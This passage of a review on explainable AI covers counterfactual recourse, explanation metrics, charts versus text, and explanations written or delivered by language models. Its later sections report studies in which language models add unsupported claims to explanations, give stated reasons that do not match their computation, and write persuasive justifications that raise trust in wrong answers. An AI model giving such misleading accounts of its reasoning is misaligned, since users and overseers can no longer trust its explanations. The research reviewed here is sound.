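From these results, the researchers built a model that first discards options beyond a person's limits and then picks the remaining one with the lowest personal cost. It predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy, but in only 32 cases (27 correct). They developed and tested it using the same study, so it might do worse with new people.

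Many participants came through university mailing lists and personal contacts, and they chose between imaginary plans, so nobody had to raise their income. Still, the study partly answers Barocas and colleagues' worry that useful advice would require lenders to pry into people's lives. An applicant can state a limit without giving the reason for it. Learning a full set of weights takes much longer and would reveal more about the applicant to the lender.

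### Computed scores and human ratings

Researchers usually evaluate new search methods with computer-calculated scores, because testing counterfactuals on people is slow and expensive. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven common scores with human judgement.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many inputs change |
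| Proximity | How large the changes are in total |
| Closeness | How far the counterfactual is from the nearest real cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed inputs are to one another |
| Oracle score | How strongly two separate models give the new result |
| Trust score | How much nearer the counterfactual is to real cases with the new result than to other cases |
| Completeness | How much of the model's feature importance the changed inputs account for |

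The researchers generated counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated people's level of obesity and detected heart disease. They selected 85 that differed widely on the seven scores and had 167 people rate them. Each counterfactual received about 24 ratings. Participants judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Their answers to these questions were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one rating.

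Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with this rating (r = 0.307), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size, including the one for proximity, which methods for finding the nearest counterfactual try to minimise.

The pattern also changed with the subject. For mushrooms, Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, people seemed to prefer counterfactuals that changed more of the important inputs. For heart disease, no score was significantly related to the ratings. The direction of these preferences is less certain than the fact that they differed between subjects. The answer scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so if the researchers did not reverse it before calculating the correlations, the preferences run the other way.

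Combining scores hardly helped predict the ratings. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of statistical model, and most did worse than guessing the average rating. In the example they examine most closely, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best combination used three scores and explained 33% of the variation, and adding more scores made the predictions worse.

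With only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Raters also disagreed considerably, which limits how well any score could match their average. Some scores could therefore still be weakly linked to people's opinions. But a developer who wants to replace user tests with a computed score needs a strong link, and the study would probably have found one if it existed.

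Liedeker and colleagues asked people to rate counterfactuals after reading them, but did not ask anyone to predict the model's next output or choose a plan. Even a score that matched the ratings perfectly would therefore measure only people's opinions of the counterfactuals.

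## A cancer-risk calculator: charts, text or both

An explanation has content (the information it gives) and a medium, such as a chart or a sentence. Studies often change both at once, as Xuan and colleagues' disease-risk experiment did. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They used QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's cancer risk from symptoms, medical history and habits.

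British general practitioners (GPs) had been reluctant to follow QCancer. In an earlier study that Rago and colleagues describe, seeing its estimate changed how inclined GPs were to refer the patient in 26% of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3%. A follow-up study added a chart showing how much each fact contributed to the estimate. GPs did not trust or use the calculator any more, and the researchers suspected that the GPs found the chart hard to understand.

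### Two ways to score a symptom

Rago and colleagues compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Both measure a patient against a healthy baseline patient. Occlusion-1 resets one fact about the patient to its healthy value, keeps the others unchanged and records how much the predicted risk changes. SHAP resets the fact under many combinations of the other facts and averages the changes.

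Suppose a small invented calculator gives these risks:

| | No indigestion | Indigestion |
|---|---|---|
| No difficulty swallowing | 1% | 3% |
| Difficulty swallowing | 5% | 20% |

For a patient with both symptoms, Occlusion-1 gives difficulty swallowing a score of 20 − 3 = 17 points and indigestion a score of 20 − 5 = 15. The scores add up to 32, although the patient's risk is only 19 points above the baseline. Together, the two symptoms raise the risk by far more than the sum of their separate effects, and Occlusion-1 counts that extra risk twice, once in each score.

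SHAP also considers what difficulty swallowing would add for someone without indigestion, which is 5 − 1 = 4 points. It then gives difficulty swallowing the average of 4 and 17, which is 10.5. Indigestion gets the average of 2 and 15, which is 8.5, so the two scores add up to 19. But a patient who wants to know how much lower the calculated risk would be without the swallowing problem needs the 17, which SHAP does not report.

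Rago and colleagues expected people to find Occlusion-1 easier because each of its scores is close to a counterfactual. One of their fictitious patients, Joyce Acorn, has an estimated 31.9% risk of stomach or gullet cancer. Subtracting each Occlusion-1 score from that figure gives the last column.

| Fact about Joyce | Healthy value | Occlusion-1 score (points) | Risk after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
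| Difficulty swallowing | None | +30.8 | 1.1% |
| Aged 65 | 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | None | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoker | Non-smoker | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | None | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index of 30.6 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

UK guidelines use a 3% risk as the threshold for referral. A counterfactual about whether to refer Joyce would mention only the difficulty swallowing, because none of the other five changes would bring the risk below 3% on its own.

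Participants saw the scores but not the resulting risks. In the text version, they read that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". This meant a rise of about 31 percentage points, from 1.1% to 31.9%, but a reader could easily take it to mean a relative rise of just under a third, from 24.4% to 31.9%.

### Members of the public and medical students

Rago and colleagues ran the same experiment with 94 members of the public, who stood in for patients, and 69 medical students, who stood in for doctors. Everyone compared a SHAP chart with an Occlusion-1 explanation, which was a chart for half of each group and text for the other half. The researchers did not present SHAP as text because they could not find a wording that was both short and faithful to the calculation.

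Each person assessed four patients. They identified the most important fact, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it. On a new page, they chose which of four sentences correctly described what the percentages meant.

Most people could find the most important fact, with 72% of the public and 86% of the students getting at least three of their four answers right. They did much worse on what the percentages meant, where guessing would give 25%. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical medical student picked the right description of Occlusion-1 about 39% of the time, though that description closely matched a note participants had read on the previous page. The students' result for SHAP and both of the public's results were between 24% and 32%, which is not reliably better than guessing.

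Neither group recognised the meaning of one method significantly more often than the other. Rago and colleagues pooled the chart and text versions of Occlusion-1 for this test, so we can't tell from it whether text improved objective understanding. Their evidence about the medium comes from the ratings.

| Comparison | Felt understanding, public | Felt understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
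|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 chart against SHAP chart | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | Chart of Occlusion-1 higher by 0.57 |
| Occlusion-1 text against SHAP chart | Text higher by 0.80 | Text higher by 0.67 | Text higher by 0.46 | No clear difference |
| Occlusion-1 text against Occlusion-1 chart | Text higher by 1.06 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

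With all media combined, both groups said they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP and trusted it more. For the public, the advantage in understanding seems to come from the text. Their average ratings were almost the same for the two charts (5.49 for Occlusion-1 and 5.62 for SHAP) but 6.55 for the text.

The students' ratings fit that account less well. They rated the Occlusion-1 chart at 6.81 and the text at 6.73, both above the SHAP chart at 6.18. The difference between the two charts was not significant (p = 0.088), but with about 35 students in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The simpler calculation may have helped the students in either medium. The evidence therefore supports Rago and colleagues' conclusion that the medium is often the critical factor more strongly for patients than for future doctors.

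Delaunay and colleagues (2025) found that the explanation technique mainly affected comprehension, while the medium mainly affected people's confidence. The two studies are compatible, since people's ratings of their own understanding are closer to a measure of confidence than to a test of comprehension.

### Why text wins in one study and pictures in another

Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, did test understanding. They showed 293 people, most of them students, screens from a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. In the weather scenario, participants imagined deciding whether a friend's lemon tree could stay on the balcony overnight. One group read that the real temperature might differ from the forecast by a certain number of degrees. Another saw a band around the forecast line on a graph, and a third got no explanation.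 Everyone then chose the best of four descriptions of how each app worked.

The average score on this test was 0.72. People who read the text scored 0.13 higher than people who saw the graphs and 0.24 higher than people who got no explanation. The graphs had no significant advantage over no explanation. Readers of the text also rated their understanding of the apps 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with the explanation 0.84 points higher. The researchers had expected the graphs to be more satisfying.

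In *Visual or Textual* (2026), Ain, Chatti and colleagues found nearly the opposite in ratings. They studied a learning website that recommends videos and articles about ideas a student has not understood. The visual explanation used coloured bands, word clouds and bar charts to show how closely a video matched each idea, and the textual one gave the same similarity scores in words and percentages. All 54 participants tried both.

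Participants trusted the system more with the visual explanation (5.64 against 5.28 out of 7) and were more satisfied (4.21 against 4.01 out of 5). Ratings of control and transparency did not differ significantly. When asked directly, 46 people preferred the visual version.

The two studies used very different amounts of text. Hein and colleagues wrote two sentences for each app. The detailed text on the learning website listed every key phrase from a video, each with up to six percentages, and people had to press a button to see even the basic similarity scores. The website's coloured bands were visible at once, and a student could use them to choose a video without reading anything, whereas the weather app's users had to learn what a band on a graph meant.

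The studies also used different measures. Hein and colleagues put their test questions in words, which made it easy to match a sentence in the explanation with one in the answers. Ain and colleagues did not test understanding. They write that visual explanations increased "appropriate trust", but their questionnaire measured only how much people trusted the system, regardless of whether it was right.

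Ain and colleagues also looked at whether personality explained who benefited. Conscientious people gained more trust and satisfaction from the visual version, agreeable people felt more in control with it, and people who decide by intuition trusted both versions about equally. The researchers tested 40 combinations of a trait and a rating, and report that these four effects remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but another study should confirm them before anyone designs explanations around personality. Technical expertise and familiarity with charts made no detectable difference to which version people rated higher.

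### Putting text beside the chart

In 2021, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert found that lay users preferred visual explanations but, according to Ain and colleagues' summary, performed better with text. Combining a chart with text improved understanding, especially for lay users.

More recently, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested the combination of text and visuals on a harder subject, Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects, used to calculate how new evidence about one of them changes the probabilities of the others. In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, they randomly gave 124 people text explanations, visual explanations, both or neither.

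In one of their networks, learning that someone used a certain sunscreen raises the probability of an imaginary skin disease by 28 percentage points. The probability rises by 32 points because sunscreen users have probably visited a beach where people catch the disease, and the sunscreen's direct effect lowers it by 4. The text version described these two routes with phrases such as "greatly increases" and "slightly reduces". The visual version coloured the arrows along each route and animated them one after another.

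The table compares the odds of a correct answer among people who had an explanation with the odds among people who had none. A value of 2 would mean the odds were twice as high with an explanation.

| What the question was about | Text | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of one piece of evidence | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How one piece of evidence changes the effect of another | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
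| The routes by which evidence has its effect | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

All nine results were significantly better than no explanation. The combination scored highest in every row, but its lead over text or visuals alone was mostly too small to be certain. It clearly beat the visual version on questions about one piece of evidence. Nyberg and colleagues also report a significant advantage over text on questions about routes, although their appendix gives p = 0.075 for that comparison.

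No version significantly helped people answer questions that required them to work out something new about the routes. The explanations made information easier to find, but participants could not apply it to cases the explanations did not cover.

When people can choose, they usually want both charts and text. Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, tested an app that recommends exercises and advice to people with chronic pain. The 262 participants first used it with either text or a chart, then with both. Of those who started with the chart, 83.7% chose the combination, as did 73.7% of those who started with text.

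The text contained information that the chart lacked. If someone reported feeling scared during an attack of pain, the chart showed that negative emotions had counted most towards the recommendation. The text added that negative emotions increase the perception of pain and that mindfulness can reduce them. Some people saw the chart only as a summary of what they had entered, not as an explanation. They may have wanted text because it gave the reason that the chart left out.

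The combination significantly improved ratings of usefulness, but not of trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction. The abstract of *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), a later journal article on the same study, reports significant gains on all five. Neither result is evidence that the combination improved understanding, which the 2023 paper leaves to future work. Everyone also saw the combination second, when they already knew the app.

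The wording of the added text also matters. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared a SHAP chart alone, the chart with generic text, and the chart with generated text tailored to the reader's background. Lay people said that the generic text made the chart clearer and that the tailored text helped more. These results again reflect how well people felt they understood. Tailored text can also introduce errors, which is a more serious problem when a language model answers questions in conversation.

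A chart can be of some use even to people who do not fully understand it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations for use under the GDPR. Some found SHAP plots confusing, and one thought plain text would suit the average consumer better. But one comment was that customers could contest a decision "even if they do not understand the explanation", because the plot would show them where to inquire further.

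### Clinicians and SHAP charts

Doctors know what the inputs to a medical model mean, but many have never learned what a SHAP value is. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of cardiovascular professionals, most participants liked the SHAP charts and found them quick to read. Several were confused at first by the axis labels and units, but a brief explanation cleared this up. Participants also asked for the normal range for each measurement, which the chart lacked. An earlier study of a tool for the nerve disease ALS, *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, concluded that clinicians did not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation.

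Two recent studies asked clinicians to judge charts with something added. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of computer analysis of clinical language, the standard SHAP charts scored individual words. Clinical experts rated charts most interpretable when they grouped the scores by symptom and came with a written summary. Every redesigned format did better than the standard charts, so the written summary alone doesn't explain the improvement. Of the experts' 20 comments, six favoured graphs with text summaries and four asked for concise formats such as bullet points.

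*Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) asked 14 health professionals in Bangladesh about a model of risk in pregnancy. In 30 of 42 responses, they preferred SHAP combined with fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules that allow a condition to be partly true. Support for the combination was weaker for the high-risk patient, with eight choosing it and six choosing SHAP with a model they could not inspect. The paper's significance test assumes the 42 responses are independent, although each person gave three. All 14 had less than five years of clinical experience.

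Clinicians want less text when they have less time to read it. In the survey *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), clinicians valued written explanations for their depth, but in intensive care and surgery they favoured formats that present the key facts quickly. A one-line summary beside a chart might suit a ward round, with the full reasoning available later.

There is less evidence that explanations change what clinicians do. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding explanations to a model's output did not significantly improve professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Most had already responded positively to the output alone. Rago and colleagues cite a study of intensive care doctors in which scores for each input were no more helpful for prescribing decisions than the prediction alone. The explanations'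 influence on those doctors was also unrelated to how well they said they understood them.

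## Explanations in conversation with a language model

Each extra version of an explanation used to take someone time to prepare. Wallis and Shortliffe scored every medical concept by hand, and the students who designed explanations for the eye-screening app rarely managed to write for patients. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reword one explanation for any number of readers in seconds. It can also answer follow-up questions from anyone, whereas Ribera and Lapedriza had proposed conversation only for domain experts.

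### From a calculation to a sentence

In the usual design, the language model neither makes the decision nor calculates the explanation. The process has four steps:

1. A predictive model, such as the lending formula, produces an output.
2. A standard method calculates an explanation, such as SHAP values or a counterfactual.
3. The language model receives the result, along with instructions about the reader.
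4. It writes a text or answers questions, and requests a new calculation when a question needs one.

*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a list of 11 functions. One returns a prediction, another finds a change that would lead to a different result, and another reports how accurate the predictive model is. The language model selects the function that fits the question and fills in details from the conversation, such as which case the user means. It prompts the user for any missing details. The function then does the calculation, and the language model puts the result into words. If the language model selects no function, it answers from its general knowledge, without any calculation.

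In a test with 71 questions, the functions' output fully supported 93.6% of the replies about one subject and 91.5% of those about another. The rest, roughly one reply in 13, went beyond the output or misreported it. The language model was small, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. The test did not check whether the output described the predictive model correctly, so a reply that matched the output could still be wrong about the predictive model.

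Suppose the invented lender gives a language model the refused applicant's score, importance scores and counterfactuals. The table shows what the model might write for three readers, and a natural-sounding sentence it might add that the calculation doesn't support.

| Reader | Supported by the calculation | Unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | "Score 0.7, threshold 1.0. Against the average applicant, income contributes −0.4 and the missed payment −0.5." | "The model learned this penalty from past defaults." |
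| Loan officer | "The application falls 0.3 short. Against the average applicant, the missed payment cost slightly more than the lower income." | "The missed payment suggests that the applicant is struggling with debt." |
| Applicant | "With an income of 37,500, or with no missed payment, you would have got the loan." | "Pay on time for six months and we will approve you." |

The sentence added for the developer might be true of a real lender, but the calculation contains nothing about the training data. The sentence added for the applicant could do the most harm, because the formula counts missed payments and later on-time payments do not cancel them.

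In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a table of facts and SHAP values about a refused loan applicant and asked for a plausible, fluent story about the refusal. The table listed the applicant's housing as rented, but the story had them living in "their own house". The applicant would notice this mistake, but a loan officer might not.

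*How good is my story?* (2024) describes a way to catch such errors. A second language model extracts a story's claims about the inputs, so that a program can compare them with the SHAP table. This doesn't work for assumptions about why an input matters, because the table contains nothing to compare them with. Gaps in the instructions also cause errors. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a language model with no information about a user's preferences made up a viewing history or a favourite film genre.

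### Stories made from importance scores

Martens and colleagues tested whether their stories helped 68 laypeople understand a credit model. Each person answered four kinds of questions, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart about a different applicant.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
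| Say how changes in two inputs would probably affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Pick the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide whether to lend (counted as correct if it matched the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were significant. The largest difference may be partly due to the test design, because GPT-4 was instructed to end each story with a summary, which readers could match to one of the answers. Answers to the second question are better evidence of objective understanding, because that question was about a change.

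In another of their surveys, lay people found the stories convincing 93.2% of the time. They had seen no SHAP values, so they could not check the stories against the calculation. Data scientists who did see the values found the stories convincing 77.8% of the time. Only 38.9% of them said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the stories to do so for a general audience. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and one respondent described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

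Adding text to a chart also improves people's ratings. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts with and without text that a language model had written from the image. On five-point scales, the text raised how well people felt they understood by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. The gain was largest for people who had seen the fewest such charts before. In *LLMs for XAI* (2024), a pilot study with 20 people, participants rated how well they felt they understood the algorithm at 4.44 out of 5 with written narratives and 4.07 with bar charts. Neither result shows that people understood more, and the extra trust in the first study did not come from better predictions.

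### Asking a question instead of searching a dashboard

Readers who can ask questions don't have to know which chart contains the answer. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets people ask about a predictive model in ordinary language. The system uses a language model only to translate each question into a command. A program then runs the command and puts the result into a fixed template, so the replies are less flexible than SimXAI's but cannot contain reasons made up by the language model.

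A study compared TalkToModel with a dashboard of charts as ways to explain a model that predicts diabetes. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. With each tool, everyone answered five questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age to the model's prediction for a particular patient.

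| Group and tool | Questions attempted | Correct among those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Machine learning group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

TalkToModel also cut the median time per question from 158.8 seconds to 76.3. Technical training gave people no advantage with the dashboard, and both groups did much better with TalkToModel. But only 53.8% of the machine learning group said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 73.3% of the health workers. One technical participant said they would almost always rather look at the data themselves.

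People had the tool open while they answered, so the test measured how easily they could find a fact. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions for which finding the right chart took several steps. TalkToModel removed those steps, but Slack and colleagues did not test what people could predict after closing it.

Nguyen and colleagues later replaced TalkToModel's conversational part with SimXAI and kept the same explanation methods. In their study of 30 people, users completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns with SimXAI.

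### Loan decisions with a chatbot

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps people decide when to follow an AI. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision. The AI was right about seven of the ten.

One group saw only the advice. The other four could also use the same five explanation methods, including SHAP values, a counterfactual and a tool for trying out changes. They accessed these through a dashboard, a chatbot with buttons, a similar chatbot that referred back to the user's own reasons, or a GPT-4 chatbot that accepted typed questions.

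| Group | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot that used their own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four groups with explanations gave up correct answers significantly more often than the group with advice alone. The GPT-4 group also did so significantly more often than the dashboard group. The evidence that explanations helped people accept good advice was weaker. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and every group scored below the 70% they would have achieved by copying the AI.

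The tests do not support the abstract's claim that conversation gave people a better understanding and more trust than the dashboard. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chatbots with buttons. These three groups rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than the advice-only group did, but the chatbots did not score significantly higher than the dashboard. Ratings of the AI's competence and of trust in general did not differ significantly either.

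The GPT-4 group scored significantly worse on objective understanding than the other three groups with explanations. However, this measure compared the three facts that people said had influenced their own decision with the facts that SHAP ranked highest, so someone who understood the AI's reasons perfectly but disagreed with them would have scored badly.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. Across the study, people who reported better understanding agreed with the AI more often and were less likely to keep their correct answers when the AI was wrong. This fits the suspicion but does not prove it, because people who tend to trust machines might both report better understanding and follow the AI more often.

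The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable than the others. The researchers recruited that group later, outside their preregistered plan, so its members may have differed in other ways. The advice was wrong for only three applicants, so each person had few chances to resist it. The finding that explanations in general made people abandon correct answers doesn't depend on the GPT-4 group.

The results are compatible with TalkToModel's. A chatbot can help people find out which input mattered most without helping them recognize wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting an AI's answer and deciding for oneself.

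### Adapting the text to the reader

A chatbot that answers individual questions should at least help people more than a fixed page of guidance does. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 42 people who predicted bicycle rentals. The researchers had trained the predictive model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw curves showing how each input affected the model's predictions. One group could ask a chatbot about the curves, and the other could read prepared questions and answers.

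After 16 practice cases, the researchers removed the help. Both groups corrected some of the model's mistakes, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with 121 for the model alone. They correctly answered about 48% of the questions on how the model worked, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The two groups did not differ in accuracy, understanding or ability to identify the model's errors. Participants made only modest use of either kind of help, and the study had so few people that it could have missed a benefit. The chatbot also answered questions without measuring anyone's expertise.

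*ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates a user's expertise from the wording of each question and the way the person types. It gives users with intermediate knowledge reasoning they can apply to other cases, and uses formal theory for experts. In the paper's examples, the adapted replies differ clearly from unadapted ones in style and structure, but a test of understanding would be needed to show whether readers learn more from the adapted replies.

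Telling a language model who the reader is may have less effect than designers expect. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, readability changed more when the instructions included information about the recommender system than when they specified the reader's expertise. In the two examples in *Mind the Prompt*, people matched 62.4% and 49.8% of the explanations to the intended reader, so many adaptations were hard to recognise.

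*I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of shopping advisers that adapt to customers' knowledge, suggests giving everyone a one-sentence explanation and letting them open further details. Readers would then choose how much detail to see, so a wrong guess about their expertise would matter less.

None of these results shows that adapted text leads to higher scores on a test of understanding than one good fixed explanation. The benefit of adapted text in *ContextualSHAP* was only self-reported. A direct test would give novices and experts either adapted text or a single carefully written text that is the same for everyone, then ask them to predict the next output of the model being explained.

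### When the language model needs explaining

A chatbot's own answers also need explaining, but a language model has no short list of inputs like income and missed payments. Researchers who study its internals look for features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a particular city. They map how these features affect one another and the answer. To check a connection, they can suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes.

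Such a map is close to a model-specific representation, though it may simplify the network and miss parts of the computation. It suits a developer looking for the source of a fault. But data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' studies misread much simpler charts, so technical training alone doesn't guarantee that someone will read a map of features correctly.

Ordinary users usually see a model's reasons in plain language. Some models write a reasoning trace, a series of steps before the answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. A model can also write a justification afterwards. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several studies, including one from 2025 on reasoning models, that found that stated reasons do not always match the computation behind an answer.

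Unfaithful reasons could still help people predict what a model will say next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people and GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

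The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. They helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the changed question. At other times they misled people. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how the model would answer about police officers. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model's answers, but the gain in accuracy is small enough that it could be due to chance.

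Palod and colleagues asked whether explanations help people spot a wrong answer. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. Each group had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
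|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the abstract, traces and justifications made people accept more answers, whether or not they were correct. The table supports this only weakly, and only for the one-sided argument. Full traces made people accept more correct answers but barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when shown arguments on both sides, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

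The helpfulness ratings are a clearer reason for caution. People said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different language model wrote the argument afterwards, so it could not be a record of how the first model reached its answer.

### The case for dialogue and the risk of persuasion

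In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that an accurate explanation can fail because of how a system delivers it. They imagine Margaret, a 72-year-old whose health app advises her to mention something to her doctor. When she asks why, the app replies with average blood pressure readings and a medication adherence score. She is confused, puts the phone down and never raises the matter with her doctor. The app might do better to give her one fact at a time and check whether she wants to know more.

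Another of their imaginary users, David, asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that it chose family-friendly parks because he had mentioned travelling with a child. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether the child affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. Wick's rebuilt explanations for expert systems carried the same risk, and a personal detail makes the explanation more convincing.

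Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, accept more of this risk. Drawing on earlier theory and interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, they propose "Explanatory AI", which would tell professionals why a recommendation makes sense in their field. Where appropriate, it would put plausibility in context ahead of complete detail about the algorithm. This could work well for a trainee nurse learning why a treatment is standard, but it is more dangerous for a nurse checking an unusual dose, who needs to know what the predictive model used. Meske and colleagues recognise that such explanations must remain faithful, and they see their approach as a complement to existing methods.

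Conversation can also make people more careful. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot did this by stating what each explanation could not show. The travel assistant could similarly run David's request several times with and without the child, and tell him whether the recommendation changed.
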